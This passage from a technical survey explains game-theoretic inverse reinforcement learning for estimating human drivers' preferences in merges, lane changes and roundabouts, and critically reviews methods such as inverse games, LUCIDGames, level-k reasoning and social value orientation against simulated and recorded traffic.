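So far, the freeway driver has chosen between yielding and holding as if certain the merging car would push in, but real drivers have to guess. If a driver thinks the merging car will push in with probability q, holding adds 2q units of closeness on average, while yielding still delays the driver by 2 seconds. A driver with a closeness weight of 2 who is sure the car will push in yields 88% of the time, and so does a driver with a weight of 4 who thinks the chance is one half. Someone who brakes for a merging car may therefore be very cautious, or may expect the other driver to push in.

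Expectations can also make a cautious driver look aggressive, as in the earlier example of a mistaken belief. If cautious and aggressive drivers all expect the merging car to wait, both types hold 88% of the time, so seeing a driver hold doesn't help identify the driver's type.

Single-driver methods must assume what the driver expected other cars to do, and many assume the driver expected what the recording shows. Suppose a driver slows to make room for a merging car, but the merging driver drops back. If the software assumes the first driver knew this would happen, it would treat the 2 seconds lost as a delay accepted for no benefit and infer that this driver hardly minds delay. The braking rule that Huang and colleagues gave the surrounding cars avoids some of these errors, but it ignores what the other drivers want. Game-theoretic methods instead derive each driver's expectations from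 the other driver's rewards.

### Best response, leader–follower play and Nash equilibrium

Suppose a person also drives the merging car. Waiting delays the merging driver by 2 seconds. If the merging driver goes while the freeway driver holds, closeness increases by 2 units for both drivers. Both drivers weight time by 1 and closeness by 2. Each cell of the table gives the freeway driver's reward first and the merging driver's second.

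| | Merging driver goes | Merging driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway driver yields | −2, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Freeway driver holds | −4, −4 | 0, −2 |

A driver's best response is the option that scores highest given what the other driver does. The freeway driver should yield if the merging driver goes and hold if the merging driver waits. The merging driver should go if the freeway driver yields and wait otherwise.

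In a Nash equilibrium, neither driver can do better by changing only their own plan. This merge has two equilibria. In one, the freeway driver yields and the merging driver goes. In the other, the freeway driver does not yield and the merging driver waits.

In leader–follower play, one driver commits to a plan first, knowing that the other will choose the best response to it. If the freeway driver leads, holding makes the merging driver wait, and the freeway driver scores 0 instead of −2. If the merging driver leads, going makes the freeway driver yield. The leader gets through first in both cases, so the prediction depends on which driver leads. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) object in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* that earlier studies assigned these roles before fitting, which can produce the wrong weights if the recorded drivers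 didn't behave that way.

The roles matter less when one driver clearly prefers one action. An aggressive freeway driver, with a closeness weight of 0.5, gets at least −1 for holding and always gets −2 for yielding. This driver holds whatever the merging driver does, so the merging driver waits, and that is the only equilibrium.

We can also infer limits on the drivers' weights from their behaviour, if we assume that behaviour is an equilibrium. If the freeway driver yields and the merging driver goes, the freeway driver's closeness weight must be at least 1. If the freeway driver holds and the merging driver waits, the merging driver's weight must be at least 1. In this game, only the driver who gives way reveals anything about their closeness weight.

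### The inverse game as an optimisation problem

An inverse game estimates several drivers' reward parameters from their joint behaviour, assuming that each responds to the others. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, write the standard version as

maximise p(y | x, u) over θ, x and u

subject to (x, u) being a Nash equilibrium of the game with parameters θ

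Here θ contains all the drivers' hidden parameters, u their steering and acceleration, x the resulting trajectories, and y the noisy measurements of x. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, maximising the probability means minimising the squared distance between the measured and equilibrium trajectories.

Software uses each driver's optimality conditions to test whether a set of trajectories is an equilibrium, because it can't check every alternative plan. These conditions require the slope of a driver's reward to be zero for small changes to that driver's own plan, with extra terms for limits such as the edge of the road or a minimum distance between cars. Because the conditions cover only small changes, they identify a local equilibrium, and a driver might still do better with a very different plan.

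For example, suppose two drivers would reach the merge point too close together and need to open up 2 seconds between them. Driver 1 gives up u₁ seconds and driver 2 gives up u₂. Driver i's cost is

Jᵢ = aᵢuᵢ² + (2 − u₁ − u₂)²

where aᵢ is the weight on delay and the second term penalises whatever part of the 2 seconds remains. Setting the slope to zero gives one condition for each driver:

aᵢuᵢ = 2 − u₁ − u₂

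If driver 1 gives up 1 second and driver 2 gives up 0.5 seconds, 0.5 seconds remain, so a₁ is 0.5 and a₂ is 1. If the software had assumed that driver 1 expected no help from driver 2, the condition for driver 1 would have been a₁ × 1 = 2 − 1, and the estimate of a₁ would have been 1, twice the correct value.

When the observations are complete and exact, the software can solve each driver's condition separately, using the other driver's observed plan. Real measurements are noisy and have gaps, and a planner on the road has data from only the beginning of a manoeuvre, so the optimisation adjusts the trajectories and the parameters together. If the engineer assumes that both drivers have the same delay weight, they must give up equal amounts of time at equilibrium, so the observed 1 and 0.5 seconds can't both be exact. In the equilibrium closest to these observations, each driver gives up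 0.75 seconds, which corresponds to a weight of 0.67.

Most methods solve for an open-loop equilibrium, in which each driver chooses a complete sequence of actions at the start. The planner solves the game again every fraction of a second to account for what has happened since. In a feedback equilibrium, each driver instead has a rule for reacting to every situation, which is more realistic but harder to compute.

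### Maximum likelihood and filters

A maximum-likelihood method returns only the parameters that fit best. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail at an intersection where an oncoming car may turn left or go straight. Before the car enters the intersection, its movement looks much the same in both cases, so many possible destinations fit almost equally well and the method returns one more or less arbitrarily. In one simulation, it estimated that the oncoming car would go straight. The self-driving car set off, and by the time the other car turned, it was too late to avoid a collision.

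The particle filter described earlier also works for games. It maintains a probability distribution over the reward parameters instead of a single estimate, but it has to compute a separate equilibrium for each particle at every update. With 1,000 particles and ten updates a second, that means solving 10,000 games a second.

*LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) reduces the number of games to solve by using an unscented Kalman filter. The filter represents the belief about all the unknown weights as one bell curve and picks a few guesses spread around its centre. The software solves the game for each guess to predict where every car will be at the next moment. The usual version of the filter uses two guesses per unknown weight plus one more, so six unknown weights require 13 games. The filter then compares the predictions with the new measurement and moves the bell curve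 towards the guesses that predicted best.

In the two-driver example, suppose the software is given that a₂ is 1 and tries 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for a₁. From the three games, it predicts that driver 1 will give up 1, 0.67 and 0.5 seconds, respectively. If the driver actually gives up 0.9 seconds, the filter lowers its estimate of a₁.

For safety, LUCIDGames also fits an ellipse around these predicted trajectories and keeps the self-driving car's planned trajectory outside it. In one simulation, the self-driving car and another car both had to get around an obstacle. The self-driving car slowed while the ellipse covered both the other driver cutting in and the other driver yielding. The ellipse shrank as the other driver's behaviour became clearer, and the self-driving car then passed the obstacle first.

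LUCIDGames ran 40 times a second with three cars, and its prediction errors quickly fell to the level of a predictor given the true weights. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest first using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to choose the features and the starting belief, then using LUCIDGames to adapt the weights to a particular driver. An earlier method, which estimated social value orientation, had to be given each driver's desired lane or speed.

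A bell curve has only one peak, so when there are distinct types of driver, the estimate can settle between them, with the same drawbacks as the averaged estimates described earlier. LUCIDGames also assumes that the other drivers know everyone's true objectives. Le Cleac'h and colleagues made this assumption so that the car would not have to estimate what other drivers believe about it. The method still worked well in their tests when they gave the simulated drivers slightly wrong information.

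### Learned Bayesian inference

Jain and colleagues move most of the computation to a training stage. They build a game solver into a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress and reconstruct data.

The first network, the encoder, takes the other car's last 15 positions and headings and produces a bell curve over 16 abstract numbers. The software draws a sample z from that curve, and the second network, the decoder, converts the sample into a possible destination for the other driver. The game solver then computes the equilibrium trajectories for that destination. Training adjusts both networks to increase

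E[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z | y) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher when the equilibrium trajectories match the observed ones. The second term measures how far the encoder's bell curve, q, is from a fixed standard one, p, and keeps q from moving further from p than the data justify. No one has to label the recordings with the drivers' true destinations, because the first term uses the observed trajectories as the check.

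Adjusting the networks requires calculating how the equilibrium changes when the destination changes slightly. The optimality conditions must still hold after the change, so the software can find the shift in each driver's plan by solving a set of linear equations.

The belief can have several peaks even though the encoder produces a bell curve, because the decoder can map neighbouring samples to very different destinations. After about 14 hours of training, the software updates its belief without a game solver. It draws 1,000 possible destinations in about 7 milliseconds. The planner still has to solve a game to choose the car's actions.

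The main test used 1,500 simulated encounters at the intersection, with the other driver equally likely to turn left or go straight. The table gives the collision rates, in percent, when the other driver turned left. A collision here means the cars came closer than they ever did when the planner knew the true destination.

| Planner | Other car arrives first | Self-driving car arrives first |
|---|---|---|
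| Learned belief, all destinations | 0.0 | 0.86 |
| Learned belief, most likely destination only | 0.78 | 2.24 |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.05 | 7.59 |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the learned prior | 16.28 | 6.03 |
| Learned prior, no use of observations | 17.83 | 7.59 |

When the other car arrived first, maximum likelihood did about as badly as ignoring the other driver's movements. Most of the improvement came from better inference, since even the planner that considered only the most likely destination rarely collided. That planner could be inefficient, though. When the self-driving car arrived first, it sometimes committed too early, so both cars tried to enter and then had to brake. Considering every destination avoided much of this but made the self-driving car slightly more cautious when the other car was going straight.

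These results, which first appeared in a 2024 conference paper, come from favourable conditions. The simulated drivers solved the same kind of game that the software assumed, and the training encounters had the same mix of turns as the test encounters.

The hidden parameter was also a destination. Every driver had the same known weights on control effort and on getting too close, so the software inferred an intention, in the terms used earlier, rather than a driving style. The collision rates therefore don't show whether the method can tell a cautious driver from an aggressive one. A separate highway test came closer to showing this, because the hidden parameter was the desired speed of a driver following another car. The belief about that speed was narrow when the driver could travel at it. When the car in front was slower, the belief correctly stayed broad with two peaks, because a driver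 stuck in traffic doesn't reveal how fast they would like to go.

The 2026 version can also use camera images, which help when a car has just come into view and has no movements to analyse yet. In one set of 500 simulations, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, as a stand-in for turn signals, though real traffic rarely provides such reliable cues. When a left-turning car arrived first, images reduced the collision rate from 1.57% to zero. In another set, the other vehicle was sometimes a truck that could not turn left because of a height limit, and images reduced the collision rate with left-turning cars from 1.73% to 0.58%. Each of these differences is a handful of simulations at most. Images more clearly reduced unnecessary steering, because the self-driving car no longer swerved away from vehicles going straight.

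### Estimating preference weights in a ramp merge

*A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights that drivers' cost functions give to distance from the goal, closeness to others, leaving the lane and control effort. A neural network computes these weights from recent movements and a map. To allow for imperfect rationality, the method pulls each driver's behaviour towards a reference pattern, more strongly when cars are close together.

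In 50 simulated ramp merges with five cars, this method had no collisions. An older method that estimates weights with the optimality conditions as constraints had three, and a planner that assumed the other cars would keep a constant velocity had six. The new method also reproduced the example trajectories most accurately, with an average error of 11.0. The older method's error was 16.1, slightly higher than the constant-velocity planner's 15.3.

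The older method did just as well in a simpler task in which two robots swapped places. The accuracy of the estimated weights is also unclear. Liu and colleagues report errors of 0.88 for the new method and 1.38 for the older one in the ramp merge, but their formula can't produce a number above 1 when the weights are positive.

An engineer might want to apply weights learned from one vehicle to another that accelerates or brakes differently. Ren and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, study this for games with linear motion, quadratic costs and no hard limits such as a minimum distance. They prove that the loss from using estimated weights instead of the true ones grows in proportion to the errors in the weights and the change in the vehicle's dynamics. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) covers weights that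 change during a manoeuvre, and bounds the estimation error for a limited number of recorded trajectories. Both results assume that the drivers are at an equilibrium.

### When drivers misjudge each other

Suppose the two cautious drivers at the merge each believe the other is aggressive. The freeway driver yields, expecting the merging driver to go regardless, and the merging driver waits, expecting the freeway driver not to yield. Both lose 2 seconds and nobody merges.

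An ordinary inverse game can't explain this with any closeness weights, because yielding to a driver who waits scores −2 and holding scores 0, however much the freeway driver dislikes closeness. The software would have to attribute it to noise or to some other preference, such as liking to drive slowly.

Khan and colleagues address this with level-2 inverse games, which estimate what each driver wants and what each driver thinks the others want. Each driver solves a private version of the game, using their own true parameters and their guesses about everyone else's. The model then combines each driver's actions from their own version and compares the result with the observations. This increases the number of parameter sets to estimate from two to four for two drivers, and from five to 25 for five drivers.

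Khan and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated lane change in which two drivers wanted the same lane and one was already in it. The hidden parameters were again intentions, namely the lane each driver wanted and the lane each believed the other wanted. Across 64 simulations, they varied how wrong these beliefs were. When the beliefs were correct, the lane change went smoothly. Moderate errors sometimes led to aggressive manoeuvres, and large errors often left the cars side by side with neither driver giving way. In some intermediate cases, the drivers were stuck at first but later resolved the conflict.

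In one of those intermediate cases, Khan and colleagues compared the two kinds of inference. Both eventually found the lane that the drivers wanted, but only the level-2 method could attribute the delay to a misunderstanding. At first it wrongly inferred that each driver thought the other was heading for the middle of the road, which explained the deadlock as well as the drivers' actual beliefs did. After the second car began to change lanes, the method correctly identified the second driver's belief. It never fully recovered the first driver's belief, because that belief no longer affected the driving once the cars had separated.

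Khan and colleagues also prove that the level-2 problem can have several locally best solutions, even in simple games, so a plausible explanation may be wrong. They designed the method for an outside observer, such as a city studying its traffic, and have not yet used it in a planner. A self-driving car would benefit from detecting that a driver has misread its intentions, because it could then make them more obvious.

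### Several equilibria and slow solvers

The merge between two cautious drivers has two equilibria, and the weights don't determine which one the drivers will follow. A game solver typically returns only one, and which one it returns can depend on its starting guess. Suppose the self-driving car's solver returns the equilibrium in which the freeway driver yields, but the freeway driver follows the other. The self-driving car goes and the driver holds, so both get the worst score in the table, even though the weights were correct and each followed an equilibrium plan. If the planner then re-estimates the driver's closeness weight from this encounter, it will get a value below 1, when the true value is 2.

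One response is to treat a driver's plan as a probability distribution over trajectories, called a mixed strategy. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025) do this in *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, learning both the usual range of movements and the cost of interaction from fewer than 100 demonstrations. In simulation, a robot using the learned model crossed the paths of four others about as well as one that knew the true model. However, drivers who randomise independently would be dangerous in the merge example. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver picks either option half the time, so in a quarter of encounters the freeway driver holds while the merging driver goes.

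*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) instead considers correlated equilibria for two cars that can each go or wait. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal that both drivers can see, such as a traffic light, coordinates their choices. The drivers at the merge could then follow each of the two safe equilibria half the time and never both go. This seems closer to real traffic, where road markings and small differences in arrival time often settle who goes first. However, the estimator has to infer how often each outcome occurs as well as the drivers' rewards.

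Computing time also limits how many cars a planner can include. Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025), in *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning*, found that computing time grows with the cube of the number of players, so six cars take about eight times as long as three. They trained a neural network to keep only the players who matter to the planner. It typically removes 50% to 75% of the players, which under the cubic rule would make the solver between 8 and 64 times faster. Their real-world data came from pedestrians, so it is uncertain how well the network would choose among cars. Leaving out the wrong car could be dangerous, because the planner would not allow for its reactions.

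### Drivers who think only a few steps ahead

Tian and colleagues reject the assumption that drivers reach an equilibrium. To reach one by reasoning, each driver would have to work out what the other will do, what the other expects them to do, and so on without end. Experiments on human decision-making show that people usually stop after a few steps.

Their alternative is level-k reasoning. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects and chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. A level-1 driver responds on the assumption that everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 driver on the assumption that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Drivers choose noisily, with probabilities given by the usual exponential formula. Each action's score is the total reward the driver expects from it if the others reason one level lower.

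In the merge example, suppose that at level 0 the freeway driver holds and the merging driver goes. With a rationality coefficient of 1, a cautious level-1 freeway driver expects the merging car to come and yields 88% of the time. A cautious level-1 merging driver expects the freeway driver to hold and waits 88% of the time. A level-2 freeway driver expects the merging driver to wait that often and yields only 18% of the time. Both freeway drivers have a closeness weight of 2, but software that ignored their levels would classify the level-1 driver as cautious and the level-2 driver as aggressive.

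The method estimates reasoning levels and weights together, much like the cluster fit described earlier, which used driver types instead of levels. It first treats every level as equally likely for each driver in a recorded encounter.

Tian and colleagues fitted the model to 30 forced merges from recorded traffic and tested it on another 15. They compared it with a model in which everyone reasons at level 1 and with a leader–follower model.

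| Model | Average distance from recorded trajectories | Correct decisions on who yields |
|---|---|---|
| Levels estimated for each driver | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader–follower | 24.02 | 60% |

The failures are what we would expect from the merge example. In one test encounter, both drivers in the level-1 model yielded until the end of the lane forced the merging driver to go. In the leader–follower model, each driver responded as if they already knew the other's recorded path, and the wrong driver yielded.

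The three models also produced different weights from the same recordings. In the model with estimated levels, merging drivers balanced progress, comfort and safety, while drivers with the right of way cared mostly about progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues find this plausible, because drivers with priority tend to leave safety to the others. In the level-1 model, both groups cared mainly about safety and comfort. The leader–follower model produced two sets of weights for the drivers with priority, depending on the random starting weights, with one emphasizing safety more and the other progress. Whether drivers with priority appear cautious therefore depends largely on the assumed form of interaction.

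The study is small, and a difference of 20 percentage points is only about three encounters out of 15. It didn't test a Nash equilibrium method, so it shows that estimating levels works better than fixing them in advance, but not that level-k reasoning describes drivers better than an equilibrium does. The method divides positions and speeds into a coarse grid, which has 250,000 cells even for two cars, so it would be hard to extend to busy traffic. It also assumes that a driver's level stays the same throughout an encounter, but in the recordings, Tian and colleagues noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete at the start, each trying to out-think the other, before one gave way.

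## Tests against recorded human traffic

Most of the drivers in the tests so far were computer programs. Recordings of real traffic contain human drivers instead, and researchers often use three collections. NGSIM contains about 45 minutes of traffic filmed by fixed cameras at two US highways. The highD recordings contain 110,000 vehicles filmed by drones above German highways. INTERACTION includes roundabouts in the US and Germany.

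Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, prefer recordings like these to data from volunteers, who may drive differently when they know someone is recording them. But NGSIM positions are less precise than those from drones, and Huang and colleagues had to smooth the NGSIM data before fitting any weights. Each driver is also in view only briefly, an average of 14 seconds in highD.

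The main limit of these tests is that a recording shows only how drivers responded to what the other cars actually did. To compare its options, a planner has to predict how drivers would have responded if those cars had acted differently.

The actions people took are not a random sample either. In the merge example, half the freeway drivers are cautious and half aggressive, and about 57% of them yield to a car that pushes in. Suppose people on the ramp are good at judging who will make room, and push in front of nine in ten cautious drivers but only two in ten aggressive ones. In a recording of this traffic, drivers would yield to 77% of the cars that push in. If a self-driving car relied on that figure but could not tell cautious drivers from aggressive ones, only 57% would yield to it.

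Most studies therefore run an easier test, checking whether a model's predictions match what the recorded driver did next. To study how a driver would react to a move that nobody made, researchers have to simulate the reaction.

### Social value orientation in 92 merges

Psychologists measure social value orientation by asking people to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied the idea to driving. In their model, a driver whose orientation is the angle φ tries to maximise

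g = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

A driver at 0° is egoistic and ignores the other person's reward. A driver at 45° is prosocial and counts both rewards equally, while one at 90° is altruistic and counts only the other person's. A driver at −45° is competitive and benefits from the other's loss. In psychological studies, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are egoistic.

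Suppose yielding delays the freeway driver by 2 seconds, while holding position delays the merging driver by 4 seconds because the ramp is about to end. Yielding then has a utility of −2cos(φ) and holding has −4sin(φ), so yielding is better at any angle φ between about 27° and 90°. With a rationality coefficient of 1, an egoistic driver yields 12% of the time, a prosocial driver 80% and a competitive driver 1%.

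Schwarting and colleagues first learned the drivers' rewards from NGSIM by inverse reinforcement learning. To estimate a driver's angle, their software computes the Nash equilibrium for each candidate angle, which gives a predicted trajectory. It gives an angle a higher probability the closer its predicted trajectory is to the driver's actual one. The software repeats this during the encounter and uses the latest estimate to predict what the driver will do next.

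The method was tested on 92 recorded merges into congested traffic. The table gives the mean squared error in predicted position, relative to a baseline in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Prediction method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.0 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best constant angle for each merge | 0.821 |
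| Game with an angle that changes during the merge | 0.753 |

The game alone reduced the error by only 5%, and most of the improvement came from the angle. Because these are squared errors, the 25% reduction means that the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions fell by about 13%.

In one of the merges, both drivers looked egoistic after two seconds, and the driver already in the lane left too little room for the other car. By five seconds, the driver in the lane had dropped back to open a gap, and their estimated angle had become more prosocial. After the other car merged, the driver closed the gap and looked egoistic again.

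A simulated merge in which the true angle was known to be 80° shows when such estimates are reliable. While the cars were far apart, the estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain. It quickly converged on the true value as the self-driving car neared the end of its lane, then drifted away again after the merge. Before and after the merge, the cars barely affected each other, so the driver's choices revealed little about the angle. A planner therefore gets a good estimate of a driver's angle only once the merge is under way, not while cruising nearby beforehand.

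### Drivers who switch policy in roundabouts

Wang and colleagues ran their online estimator, which weighs self-interest, courtesy and a preference for predictable reactions, on 219 pairs of cars in three roundabouts. In each pair, one car was entering and the other was already inside. The table shows the percentage of time for which each weight was the largest. (The German figure for self-interest is what remains after the other two.)

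| Drivers | Self-interest | Courtesy | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering, US, stop sign | 27 | 49 | 23 |
| Already inside the same roundabout | 46 | 43 | 9 |
| Entering, US, yield sign | 31 | 31 | 38 |
| Entering, Germany, yield sign | 35 | 14 | 51 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the high figure at the stop sign as courtesy from drivers who don't have the right of way. But the law requires those drivers to stop, and the method has no feature for obeying the law, so it may count obedience as courtesy. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to culture, but they compared only one roundabout in each country, with 25 pairs of cars in the US and 26 in Germany, and the roundabouts may differ in layout or traffic.

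Drivers also switched from one dominant weight to another. In one encounter, both drivers began at moderate speeds and looked self-interested. Then one sped up and the other slowed down, and predictability became the dominant weight in the estimates for both. Most drivers switched no more than three times per encounter. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason not to expect frequent switching, but even two or three changes within a few seconds are a lot for weights meant to describe a person's preferences.

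The estimates improved some predictions. For entering drivers, the squared error one second ahead was 19% lower than under the assumption that everyone is purely self-interested. For drivers inside the roundabout, it was only 3% lower, and only when the estimates started from the typical weights that the study itself had found. From the other starting points, the predictions were no better than assuming self-interest, and up to 11% worse.

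In encounters where courtesy clearly dominated, the estimated weights cut the error by 60%. But Wang and colleagues used the estimates to select those encounters, which makes a large gain likely. Assuming a courteous driver from the start cut the error there even more, by 69%, because the estimator needs time to detect courtesy.

### A lasting trait or a response to the situation

An angle that measures personality shouldn't depend much on which lane the driver is in, but Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were significantly more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. The same person may merge at one junction and drive straight through the next, so unless competitive people merge more often, much of this difference comes from the role. Schwarting and colleagues also suggest that a self-driving car could become more competitive when it has to merge.

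*SocialTraj* assumes that a driver's angle stays the same during a short interaction, but this is contradicted by its own example of a merge recorded on Interstate 80. The estimated angle of the driver in the target lane starts near 0°, climbs to about 135° as they make room, then falls to about 22°. The merging driver's angle also ends up near 135°, while this driver is speeding up again. The cosine of 135° is negative, so taken literally the angle means that the driver wants to be worse off, which is hard to believe of someone accelerating into open road.

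The estimate of a driver's values can change even when the values are constant, if the software leaves out a feature that affects the driver's choices. Suppose the freeway driver's angle is always 45°. Early in the merge, when plenty of ramp remains, the merging driver would lose only 1 second by waiting, and the freeway driver yields 33% of the time. Near the end of the ramp, the merging driver would lose 4 seconds, and the freeway driver yields 80% of the time. If the software ignores the length of the ramp and always assumes 4 seconds, it will estimate an angle of about 17° from the early behaviour and 45° from the later behaviour.

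The better predictions from a changing angle also don't show that the angle measures a driver's social preferences. Any number that software keeps refitting to a driver's latest movements will reflect that the driver has begun to brake, and so will improve the forecast for the next few seconds. A fair comparison would test the angle against a number with no social meaning, such as the driver's desired speed, updated equally often.

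Other researchers have changed the concept itself. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) writes the angle as a function of time. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a lot about their own outcome, from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's. This is because the formula's cosine and sine can't both be small. The paper also points out that drivers usually can't see where someone else is trying to go, so they can care about that person's safety and comfort but not their goal.

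Whether the angle measures personality may not matter for prediction during a merge, because the planner only needs an estimate of how cooperative the driver is being now. But it matters a great deal if engineers want to store and reuse a driver's weights. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward transfers to new places only if it captures a stable preference instead of local conditions such as congestion.

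Anonymous recordings can't show whether a driver's style lasts, because each driver passes the camera once. Testing this requires repeated recordings of known people. *Driving Like Yourself* begins to test this by comparing driving styles within and between individuals. Its reward model reproduced the measured styles well, which supports the idea that people differ in ways that software can learn. The result is weaker evidence about strangers, whom a self-driving car sees for only a few seconds.

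### Individual and shared rewards on US 101

Huang and colleagues tested whether it is worth fitting a separate reward to each driver instead of using one shared reward. They selected 100 drivers from NGSIM, half of whom changed lanes. For each driver, they fitted weights to 35 five-second clips and tested them on 15 others. They fitted the shared reward to 150 clips from 20 drivers. They measured error as the distance, after five seconds, between the driver's real position and the nearest of the model's three most probable trajectories.

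| Model | Error with recorded surrounding traffic (m) | Error with forecast traffic (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | 2.07 | 2.32 |
| Shared reward | 2.68 | 2.72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model with MOBIL | 4.50 | – |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 | – |

For the first column, the models received the paths that surrounding cars would take if the driver didn't disturb them, which a car on the road wouldn't have. For the second column, the software had to forecast these paths, and the advantage of individual rewards fell from 0.6 to 0.4 metres. The two simpler models were also at a disadvantage because they produced only one trajectory each, while the reward models were scored on the best of three.

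The test probably also favours the individual rewards. Neighbouring clips of the same driver overlap by almost four seconds. Since Huang and colleagues chose the training clips at random, more than nine in ten test clips would have a neighbour in the training set. The individual weights were therefore mostly tested on driving that was partly included in their training data, which was not true of the shared weights for most drivers. Training on the first 40 seconds and testing on the last 20 would have been a harder test, and would also have shown whether the weights stay the same for a minute.

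A more convincing result came from removing the feature that represents the braking a driver forces on others. The error rose from 2.07 to 2.20 metres for individual rewards and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres for the shared reward, which suggests that people take the drivers behind them into account.

Shared weights can work well for a narrow task. When Morales and Ferreri tested the weights they had fitted to side-by-side riders on pairs left out of the fit, the riders' actual choices had an average rank of 0.90 among the candidates, where 1 is the best and 0.5 is chance. On the full data, the fitted weights gave the actual choice a typical probability of 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for equal weights and 0.8% for random guessing. So the choice of features alone accounted for over half of the improvement over chance.

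### Fitted drivers that crash

All these scores measure the average distance between predicted and real positions. Siebinga and colleagues argue that such averages can hide serious mistakes. If a model wrongly predicts that a driver will scrape the car in the next lane, the error looks small because the predicted path may be less than a metre from the real one. They criticise the Schwarting study on these grounds, and the criticism also applies to the Huang study.

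One proposed test checks first which manoeuvre the model performs, and then how it performs it. Its developers tried it on a reward model copied from one of the first interaction-aware planners. The model's four features are deviation from a desired speed, position in the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, and closeness to other cars. They collected 5,581 lane changes to the left from highD and tried to fit separate weights to each one. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right lane when it is free, and the model has no feature for that rule.

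The fit failed for 2,302 of the lane changes, or 41%. Siebinga and colleagues used the local approximation of Levine and Koltun, which breaks down when the reward curves upward around the driver's path. They traced most failures to the speed feature. They didn't know anyone's desired speed, so they used the highest speed at which each driver was recorded. Every driver was then below the "desired" speed almost all the time, and the optimization often moved toward weights that rewarded deviation from it. Forcing the speed weight to remain a penalty might have prevented many failures. Morales and Ferreri restricted the signs of their weights in this way.

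Siebinga and colleagues then put each of the 3,279 successfully fitted models back at the start of the scene from which it had learned. They also gave it perfect knowledge of where every other car would go. All the human drivers had changed lanes safely, but most of the models didn't:

| What the fitted model did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
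| Stayed in lane behind another car | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

If we include the failed fits, fewer than a quarter of the original lane changes produced a model that also changed lanes.

Even those models drove differently from people. When they changed lanes, their average time gap to the car ahead was 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 seconds for people. They were also closing in on that car more quickly. At the reported averages, a model would have reached it in about 2 seconds and a person in about 5. The models that stayed in their lane tailgated, whereas people let the gap grow and shrink around a preferred distance.

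A planner that relied on these models could accelerate into a space that another driver was about to enter, because it had predicted that the driver would stay in lane. It could also be too cautious if it predicted aggressive driving from someone who was going to leave a normal gap. Siebinga and colleagues didn't connect the model to a planner, so how often either mistake would lead to danger is unknown.

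### How a collision feature lowers its own weight

The software produced drivers that crash, even though it learned from thousands of safe lane changes, because its collision feature has a fixed shape. The feature is highest at the centre of another car and falls off with distance, more slowly along the road than across it. Fitting can change the feature's weight, but not where it applies.

Suppose a driver is behind a slow truck and moves left, in front of a car travelling at the same speed as the driver. The move raises the collision feature from 0.2 to 0.6, because the car in the left lane is nearer than the truck. Assume that the move brings no benefit in the short time that the model considers. The model then gives the lane change a probability of 12% with a collision weight of 5, 40% with a weight of 1, and 50% with a weight of zero. The driver did change lanes, so the fit lowers the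 weight. Only the moments when the driver kept away from other cars prevent it from falling further.

In the same scene, the fitted model has a collision weight of 0.5. It doesn't change lanes, because moving left still has a slightly lower reward than staying. As it catches up with the truck, braking might lower the reward by 1 unit for lost speed, while carrying on might raise the collision feature by 0.8. At a weight of 5, carrying on would lower the reward by 4 units, so the model would brake. At a weight of 0.5, carrying on lowers it by only 0.4 units, so the model drives into the truck. Siebinga and colleagues found this pattern when they examined individual collisions. They note that hand-picked weights would probably have mistimed the lane change, while the learned weights led to crashes.

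The study's model planned only five steps ahead, like the original planner, but each step was one frame of the recording, or a twenty-fifth of a second. Its horizon was therefore 0.2 seconds, in which a car at the average highway speed travels about 6 metres. A lane change takes several seconds, so almost all of its benefits fell beyond that horizon. No set of weights could make this model move into a slow left lane to pass a truck further ahead, as a person might. With a longer horizon, the truck would have raised the collision feature for a driver who stayed in lane, and the lane change would have looked sensible. The results are therefore strong evidence against this combination of features and horizon, but they don't show how much of the failure is due to the features alone.

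Siebinga and colleagues also fitted each model to a single lane change. They doubt that more examples would help much, because better weights can't correct a feature that misrepresents danger.

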